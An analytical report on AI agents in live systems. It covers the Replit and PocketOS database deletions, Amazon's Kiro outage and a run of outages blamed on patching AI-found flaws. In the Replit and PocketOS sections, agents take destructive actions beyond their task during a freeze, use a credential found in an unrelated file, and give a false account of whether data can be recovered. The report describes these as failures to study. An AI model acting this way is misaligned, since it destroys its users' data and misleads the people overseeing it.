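Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one desk kept producing price quotes from the test data, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to its recovery checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders too. The loss came from a drill that Knight had not properly ended, which weakens the case for recommending such drills without qualification.

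The rule was sound, and the first two requirements alone might have limited the loss to a small fraction of $460 million. Knight met them on paper, but its order router did not apply them. Patriot units could likewise meet the requirement for "positive human control" only on paper.

### What regulators did next

The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. The consultant later had to report on whether Knight was enforcing the new procedures, which was useful because the firm's earlier written procedures had meant so little. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to check their own controls, including whether they could halt a malfunctioning system.

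In 2014 the SEC adopted separate rules on the reliability of computer systems at exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues, but these did not cover brokers like Knight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, issued guidance in 2015 on developing, testing and supervising trading algorithms. It is hard to tell how many accidents these measures prevented, because losses on Knight's scale were already rare.

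FINRA addressed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, decide where a person must be involved, track the agent's actions, and restrict what it can do. The report created no new legal requirements.

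The Market Access Rule is stricter and applies to orders produced by any kind of software. A broker that lets an agent trade therefore needs automatic limits, and its chief executive has to certify them. No such rule covers most of what an agent might do elsewhere in a bank, such as changing customers' records or updating software.

### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Several officials and executives blamed a rush to update software to fix security flaws that AI had found.

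The failures had different immediate causes. The table draws on Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug* (2026), Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* (2026), and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Outage | Effect | Published explanation | Specific link to fixes for AI-found flaws |
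|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email down for almost a day | Software bugs, one of them dating from July | None |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Nationwide halt to flights and more than 12,000 cancellations | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Hours of trouble with online banking and payments | A software bug in hardware on the bank's premises | A senator's office and anonymous sources |
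| United Airlines, 16 November | Some pilots' applications down for 30 minutes | An internal technical problem | None |
| NSA, 17 November | Classified internal network down | None | The same senator's office and anonymous sources |
| Apple, by 18 November | Interruptions to services including Apple Pay | An internal update | None |

The bank outages of November 2026 were mainly an outage at JPMorgan Chase. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays for major* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working, but their customers had trouble when dealing with Chase, for example through Zelle, a system for sending money between accounts at different banks. Chase said other banks were affected only in transactions with it. According to *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026),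 Chase also said customers still had access to their accounts and funds, but thousands of people reported difficulty reaching their accounts online.

### How finding flaws faster can cause outages

AI models can now search software for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, much faster than people can. Each vulnerability needs a patch, a software change that removes it. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found*). The security firm Qualys calculated for Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that the November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

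Organizations that use Microsoft's software have to test such patches against their own systems before installing them. AI has sped up the search for flaws, but testing still depends on the same staff, test equipment and maintenance hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has 1,000 hours a month for testing and the number of patches rises eightfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
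| Patches per month | 100 | 800 |
| Testing hours per patch | 10 | 1.25 |
| Share of patches that would break something | 2% | 2% |
| Share of those caught in testing | 90% | 50% |
| Faulty patches that go live per month | 0.2 | 8 |

The bank used to install a faulty patch about once every five months and now installs about two a week. The rate rose fortyfold because there are eight times as many patches and weaker testing misses five times as large a share of the faults. Even if the bank added enough testers to catch 90% of the faults again, 1.6 faulty patches a month would still go live. To get back to the old number of outages, it would also have to make each patch less dangerous, for instance by trying it on a few machines first.

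The example also treats patches as independent, which probably makes it too optimistic. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often change basic components that many other programs rely on, and that they can go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full test cycle. Two patches that each pass a test may still conflict when a bank installs both on the same night.

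In October 2026, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Contractors can install patches soon after they arrive, but they need longer to learn which of a bank's older systems depend on each other, and that knowledge is the part of organizational capital that prevents outages.

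Delaying patches is also dangerous. If the bank in the example kept its old standard of testing, it would fall behind by 700 patches a month, and attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that researchers and companies had publicly disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. That share, about 1.4%, suggests that many patches could wait for a proper test, but nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and the share may be low partly because companies patch quickly.

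Experts therefore disagree about whether the outages were failures. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that they were a "failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

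Steinhauer's argument is strong if the alternative to a few hours' outage is a serious theft of data, but weaker if a bank could have avoided both by testing the riskiest patches first and rehearsing how to remove a bad one. No one has published the details of Chase's release, so it isn't possible to tell which applied there.

### Who blamed what, and on what evidence

Officials were most confident that nobody had attacked the systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also ruled out a hostile actor, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain. These officials had an interest in calming the public, but Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also saw no indication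 of a coordinated attack (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026).

Some officials at first treated an attack as a real possibility. Banking regulators contacted lenders to make sure the incidents were not linked to one, and the Treasury also made inquiries, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. These checks were a precaution, and none of these officials publicly blamed an attacker.

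There is also good evidence that changes to live systems caused several of the outages. Apple blamed an update, and the FAA blamed its own cable work, although it was still investigating the root cause. An FBI official traced the problem at Chase to a software release earlier the same day, which would be consistent with the bank's statement about a software bug. However, Lichtenberg got the official's account second-hand, through Fox Business.

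The evidence that the faulty changes were fixes for flaws found by AI is weaker. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private conversations, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that they were. Stanciuc notes that her own publication, The Next Web, had not verified the report. A spokesperson for Warner's team separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the banks and the NSA. Warner's office may have learned this from the same conversations, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence. Executives also have some reason to prefer this explanation, because breaking systems while trying to protect them looks better than breaking them through carelessness.

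Others applied the explanation more widely. Clayton said the disruptions occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before, and Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of them. But the two outages with the most detailed public explanations, at Microsoft and the FAA, do not fit this account well. One of Microsoft's bugs had gone unnoticed since July, and the FAA outage involved replacing copper wire, which is not a security fix. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

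Mullin was the only official to suggest that AI itself was causing the outages. He told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. He said the idea came from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who theorized that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm slower systems. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid, but neither he nor Mullin offered evidence. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, and Warner rejected the idea of rogue AI (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*).

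On the public evidence, AI added to the work of the people who maintained some of these systems but did not itself act on them. No one has shown that an agent wrote, approved or installed the change that disrupted Chase. The outages still matter to organizations that deploy agents, because an agent that writes code or proposes repairs adds to the same queue of changes that people must test.

Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, called Chase's outage an "isolated incident". His agency still planned a thorough investigation, according to Kitson (2026), in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs, but rushed updates can*. The SEC took more than 14 months to publish its findings on Knight, and bank examiners usually keep theirs confidential. Nobody can classify the outage as a premature deployment or as an uncontrolled change until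 somebody publishes what Chase tested, who approved the release and how staff reversed it.

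## Small companies: the databases deleted at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted the database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service where customers build and host software. In April 2026 another agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. JPMorgan Chase has published very little about its outage, but Lemkin and PocketOS's founder both described their accidents publicly within about a day. Both got their data back, though neither knew at first that they could.

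### What a coding agent can do in a live system

A coding agent writes and runs software for a person who describes the task in ordinary language. To work on a live system, the agent needs credentials, such as an access token. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it has permission. The receiving system checks the token but usually cannot tell who sent it, so a token made for a script also works for an agent that finds it in a file.

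The agent also needs a way to issue commands, typically a command line, from which it can search files, run programs and send requests over the internet. Hosting companies let customers manage their servers through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from programs, and a one-line request can delete a database.

Finally, the agent receives instructions. The tool's maker writes some, the customer may add rules for a project, and the user types requests during the work. All of these reach the model as text. They make some actions more or less likely, but they don't remove the agent's access to any command or credential.

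### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies, by "vibe coding", or describing the software and letting an AI write it. The deletion happened on the ninth day, 18 July. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry gives that date, and it matches TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, which puts the fourth day on 13 July.

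Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters but kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Fast Company, in an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin used Replit's own rollback function, as the news aggregator Particle's *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database* says he did on 19 July. Replit already let users roll back code and data together, and The Stack points out that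 Replit's documentation mentioned database changes.

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, and according to NDTV he had also complained about fake data and false test reports. But SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer may have been a guess. Either way, a user who believed that answer might have given up on data that was still there.

The harm was limited. Lemkin was still building the app, and none of these accounts describes customers losing service. But Replit used one database for both development and live data, so the same deletion could have done much more damage a few months later. Lemkin had not realized that the database was shared, though some other users had. A reply in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, an undated forum thread that appears to predate the accident, explains that Replit offered no direct way to separate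 development data from live data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), from which the main steps are clear:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of PocketOS's system, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
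2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had a realistic chance to step in.

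Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also dates it to 24 April. Crane gave the time since the deletion as 30 hours, but reports often describe this as a 30-hour outage, as does the AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When Crane posted, PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Neither Crane nor Railway has said how long the service was down before that.

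On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the missing three months of data on Sunday 26 April, about two days after the deletion, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April, probably because of a time-zone difference. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back.

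The claim that the agent deleted the backups is only partly right. Railway stored customers' ordinary backups in the same volume as their data, but it also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab says the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane had publicly reported the deletion within ten minutes, but more than a day later Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. Railway had the backups, but it seems to have lacked a routine for passing a customer's emergency to someone who knew how to use them.

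### What each party left open

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ran destructive commands during a freeze and gave a false answer about recovery | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and used a token meant for something else |
| Customer | Relied on written warnings and did not know that one database served both purposes | Kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no usable backup of its own newer than three months |
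| Tool maker | Gave the agent access to live data and offered no enforceable freeze | Cursor did not stop the request, although it advertised guardrails against destructive commands |
| Hosting company | The same company as the tool maker | Railway allowed instant deletion through its API and did not make the token's reach clear |

Both accidents involved excess authority. The agents needed to change test data or code, and they could delete live data.

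Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway tokens couldn't be limited to one environment or one kind of action. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's documentation, *Public API*, suggests that each is partly right. A customer can limit a token to a single environment, such as staging or production, but the documentation doesn't describe any dashboard token that allows domain changes but not deletions. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, even the narrowest of these tokens might have been able to delete the live database.

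Railway also had a recent warning that did not involve AI. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one with the same API request and lost production data. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made through its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. Railway's staff had already explained this to the customer when Cooper wrote, after the PocketOS deletion, that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible".

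That exchange is good evidence of premature deployment because it shows what was missing before the accident. Railway was promoting a connection for AI tools the day before PocketOS lost its data. The agent did not use that connection, but Railway was inviting agents onto a platform where one mistaken request could delete a customer's database.

### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

Crane was particularly angry that the agent had broken its rules. When he asked for an explanation, it listed the principles it had violated, which he and many reporters called a confession. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and the sequence of commands is better evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what produced the action.

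The text does show that a written rule can be worded too narrowly for its purpose. It quotes an instruction never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the wording doesn't cover a request to delete a storage volume, though a sensible engineer would see that the rule's purpose does. Crane says PocketOS's own project rules also failed to prevent the deletion.

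Even a clearer rule would have depended on the agent to follow it. Railway's server received a valid token and a request to delete a volume, and it had no access to the instructions Cursor or Crane had given the agent. If the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, the server would have enforced that limit and refused the request, however the agent had interpreted its instructions.

The same applies to Lemkin's freeze. An administrator can enforce a freeze by revoking the agent's write access to the database, so that it cannot change the data even if it tries. Lemkin warned the agent eleven times, but this did not remove any of its permissions.

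Instructions can still make accidents rarer. Suppose a rule makes an agent so careful that it tries to delete live data in only one task in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration. If a small firm's agents perform 10,000 tasks a year, its chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

Most such firms would go years without trouble and might conclude that the rule worked. A hosting company with 1,000 of these customers would see about 100 attempts a year. An enforced limit would block those attempts.

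Enforced limits can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" but the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A bug in Cursor would not have disabled a limit in the hosting company's system.

### What the vendors changed

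Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, the company began separating development and production databases, at first in a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also announced easier restoration, agent access to its documentation, and a planning mode in which users could discuss plans without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

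Separating the databases is an enforced limit, and it addresses the main cause of Lemkin's accident. But according to Replit's current documentation, publishing an app also copies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database into production, including table deletions. An agent could therefore still remove live data if the user published without noticing the change. Replit's *Create a Production Database When Publishing* explains that customers with some older apps have to create the separate database themselves.

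Recovery has also become a little more complicated, because rolling back the agent's work no longer affects production data, which has a separate restore function. Replit's *Data recovery* says the Core plan keeps seven days of history, so a Core customer who notices a loss after eight days cannot use that function to undo it.

A week after the accident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that it had changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Deployment scripts had relied on the API to carry out commands at once, which helps explain why Railway had let the API delete volumes immediately.

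The delay makes recovery easier but does not limit what an agent can do. An agent with the same token could still take a company offline, and someone would have to notice the deletion and reverse it within two days. Abdelwahab said Railway would reconsider how it presents its tokens. In a later forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that Railway had none and that the customer should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which was the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

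The delay also applies only to deletions of whole volumes. Another customer, who had lost data to a command run inside the database, asked Railway for the same help PocketOS had received. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that the situation was very different because Railway's safeguards applied to deletions of its infrastructure. Such a customer needs a backup of the database's contents. Railway still warns on its *Backups* page that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

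Abdelwahab also claimed that Railway's connection for AI tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers only a fixed set of commands, but an agent can still misuse a command it is allowed to run. He says Railway's own assistant holds destructive changes for a person to review. However, a customer reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the assistant had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. This is a single customer's account, and the thread contains no reply from Railway.

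Tom's Hardware noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Railway restored the data. Leib had asked both for comment.

### Model, access or product

Each agent did something destructive that nobody had asked for, and a competent engineer would probably have stopped to ask. Better models should make such bad decisions less often, but more human-like judgement would not have made Railway's API safe, because a customer fixing a problem by hand deleted the wrong volume on 13 April.

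Others saw an ordinary failure to manage access. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the PocketOS accident partly to a decision to give an agent access to production, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* said PocketOS had used the agent on live infrastructure. By Crane's account, however, he had assigned the agent a task in staging and did not know that the token could delete production data. Still, he had left the token where the agent could access it, and could have discovered the problem by checking the token's permissions.

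Crane blamed the industry for selling connections between agents and live systems before making those connections safe. His losses gave him a reason to blame the vendors, but their later changes support much of his complaint. Replit had advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" while keeping test and live data together. Railway had a 48-hour delay in one part of its product but not in another. Both companies added the missing protection within about a week, so it was evidently feasible.

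The agents' broad access best explains how one mistaken command could do so much damage. In both cases, the vendor was responsible for much of the missing routine for limiting that access. Lemkin had no ordinary setting for giving Replit's agent a separate database, and Crane may not have been able to create a token that could change domains but not delete data.

### What a small firm can supply

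A company with a few employees cannot be expected to have a release team or a permissions specialist. Many customers of vibe-coding services buy them because they don't have a developer. A vendor that sells to such customers has to assume that they will accept its default settings and may not know which questions to ask.

Vendors can also add a safeguard once for all their customers. They see accidents across their whole customer base, while a small firm may see none until it loses its own data. So it is reasonable to expect vendors to separate test data from live data, offer access tokens that can be limited to certain actions as well as certain environments, and delay irreversible deletions. Crane also wanted vendors to require confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, such as approval by text message, and to publish commitments on how quickly they would recover lost data.

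Some precautions are still up to the customer, because a vendor cannot know which data a business most depends on. The most useful is probably a recent copy of the database, kept with a different provider and protected by a password or token that the agent cannot reach. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup to get its customers working again before Railway found the rest of the data. A daily copy would have reduced that gap to about a day at most, whatever had caused the deletion.

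A small firm can also remove tokens from the files an agent can read, and it can run the agent on a computer with no connection to the live system. If a vendor offers no read-only token, a token created from an account with fewer permissions may work instead. A reply in *API Token Read Only Access*, another Railway thread, says that tokens should inherit the permissions of the user who creates them. The firm would need to test this on an expendable database before relying on it.

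A small firm could restore a backup once, before an emergency, to learn whether the copy works and how old it is. This takes perhaps an afternoon. The firm could also ask its hosting company in advance whom to contact about deleted data, since PocketOS waited about two days for a restoration that took 30 minutes.

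## A large technology company: Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026

A small firm like PocketOS may have nobody whose job is to manage permissions or check releases, but Amazon has long experience of both. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), earns about 60% of the company's operating profits by running computer systems for other businesses. Its engineers have reviewed their own failures for more than two decades through a process called Correction of Error. Yet in December 2025 one of Amazon's own coding agents was involved in a 13-hour outage, and after a run of failures on its shopping site in March 2026, an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. These incidents suggest that general organizational capital is not enough to run AI agents safely.

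### The Kiro incident

AWS launched Kiro, the coding agent involved in the December incident, in July 2025. The main account of the incident, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

In mid-December, engineers let Kiro change the system behind AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending on AWS. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. This is harmless in a test copy, but in a live system customers lose the service until the environment is rebuilt. The outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder.

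Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) reports that two people normally have to approve such a change. But employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions as that engineer. The engineer in this case had unusually broad permissions, and nobody else had to approve what Kiro did.

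According to the Financial Times' sources, the two-person sign-off did not apply to the permissions Kiro was using. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Kiro had been assigned to fix a bug and "bypassed" the sign-off, a word that could suggest the agent found a way around a working control.

### How an agent can pass a check meant for people

Amazon hasn't published how its approval check works, but controls of this kind usually depend on the engineer's role. When an engineer asks to change a live system, software looks up the role attached to the engineer's credentials and, for most roles, holds the change until a colleague approves it. Some elevated roles skip approval because an engineer repairing a failed service at night may not be able to wait for a colleague.

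People grant such an exemption because they know that those who hold it are experienced, seldom use it, and would hesitate before deleting a live system. The software checks only the role, so when an agent runs with an engineer's credentials, its request passes just as the engineer's would. The reasons for trusting the engineer don't apply to the agent.

An agent can weaken two-person sign-off even where nobody is exempt from it. If the agent submits a change from its own account and the engineer who gave it the task approves, the log contains two names, but only one person has looked at the change.

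A company can close this gap by giving each agent its own identity with narrower permissions. It can also require a second person's approval for actions such as deleting a live environment, whether a person or an agent requests them.

One AWS team later showed that an agent can be useful with little power to change things. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, 96.9% of its tool calls only read information, and engineers must review any fix it drafts. The article appeared on Kiro's website and mostly concerns diagnosis, which needs fewer permissions than repair.

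### Amazon's account of the December outage

In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected a single service in one of Amazon's 39 regions and did not affect computing, storage or databases. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage. It had nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

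Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take.

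The two accounts agree about the permissions, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. They differ mostly over whether to call this an AI failure. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. Its claim of "coincidence" is harder to defend, because the engineer's broad access did no harm until it was used to delete a live system, which an engineer working by hand might never have done.

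Amazon has not explained whether the engineer approved the deletion or let Kiro act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not ask for approval. In that case, the accident came from giving the agent too much authority. If the engineer approved the deletion without understanding it, supervision had failed as well.

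The new safeguard is also ambiguous. The Stack questioned whether "production access" included access for an agent. If a colleague reviews an engineer's access only once, when Amazon grants it, an agent might later use that access without further review.

The Financial Times' sources described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident disrupted only internal work.

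### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week.

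The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the problem and asked staff to attend, though it was normally optional. The Financial Times obtained his email and a briefing note, and published extracts in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had wide effects. It listed several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

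Somebody removed the note's reference to generative AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg, who cites the Financial Times' comparison of two versions. Managers may have decided that the reference was wrong or would be embarrassing.

Amazon gave a different account in a public statement. It said the recent outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon considered the cause unrelated to AI and faulted its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It also said that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

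Amazon's statement and the note can both be accurate, because Amazon was describing about a week of outages, while the note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. An "AI-assisted change" could also be one that an engineer wrote by hand after asking an agent for advice. Amazon has not identified which outage involved the outdated wiki, so it isn't clear whether AI had any part in the six-hour failure.

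Whether Amazon added new reviews after the outages is also disputed. The Financial Times, citing the note, reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced any new approval requirement. A quotation from the article in a discussion thread started by the forum user cobolcomesback reads "will now require", but a later copy of the article has only "require", so the rule may already have existed. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the extra reviews as fact. CNBC, cited by Roytburg, reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

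| Point | Evidence | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer using Kiro had overly broad permissions | Amazon's own statements | Confirms it |
| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Four unnamed sources | Blames access settings and does not address the deletion |
| Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours | The same sources | Calls the interruption "brief" |
| Nobody else had to approve Kiro's changes | Unnamed employees | Made peer review mandatory afterwards |
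| AI-assisted changes contributed to a run of retail incidents | An internal note seen by the Financial Times | Accepts that AI tools were involved in one incident |
| AI-assisted changes need senior approval | The same note | Denies that it added a requirement |

### Outdated advice and lost staff

Last Week in AWS, an independent commentary site, criticized Amazon's distinction between bad code and bad advice. Amazon has a point, since the same outdated wiki page could have misled an engineer who read it directly. But an engineer who opens the page may see when a colleague last edited it, or know that the team responsible has since changed the system. An agent's answer can leave out these signs that the page is outdated. If that happened here, the agent removed an informal check that nobody had thought of as a safeguard.

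Outdated instructions can mislead even a capable reader, so they could be enough to explain the bad advice. Wharton's commentary instead blames a basic limitation of language models, which it argues cannot reason about consequences. Somarouthu's team treats the problem as one of maintenance, and its agent corrects documentation that has misled it.

Amazon was also losing people who knew its systems. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. If the engineers are right, the loss of experienced staff may have caused some of the trend that the note linked to AI, and the two causes would be hard to separate. Engineers with fewer colleagues to ask are also more likely to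 rely on an agent's advice.

### Why general competence was not enough

Amazon already had a rule that could have stopped Kiro's change, but it had apparently not worked out how the rule would apply to software acting with an engineer's permissions. Knight Capital had a comparable gap in 2012, when the group responsible for its order router had no written release procedures, though other groups at the firm did.

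Amazon's use of Kiro on live systems therefore looks premature. The company made peer review mandatory only after the outage, so before then at least one engineer, or an agent using that engineer's access, could change a live system alone. This is an inference from a later fix, so it is weaker evidence than a permission list from before December would be. The admission in March that safeguards were incomplete is more direct evidence, but it also came after the outages.

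Meanwhile, Amazon was tracking how many developers used AI. Employees told the Financial Times that the target was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A team could meet that target without restricting what its agents could do. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to emphasize results over the choice of tools. Terkowitz (2026) announced the change in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*.

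Amazon's general competence probably limited the damage. The December outage stayed within one service in one region, and nobody has reported lost data. At PocketOS, by contrast, a single deletion removed records that its customers' businesses depended on. Amazon's competence seems to have reduced the loss from a destructive action without preventing the action, which is hard to explain if organizational capital is a single stock.

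### Whether the outages were unusual

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A handful of outages cannot refute this, because the company makes far more changes than it used to. According to 智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a report from an AWS conference, retail teams that reorganized their work around agents release code a median of four times as often as in 2025, and dozens of teams release at least ten times as often. These figures date from December 2026, so the increase by March was probably smaller.

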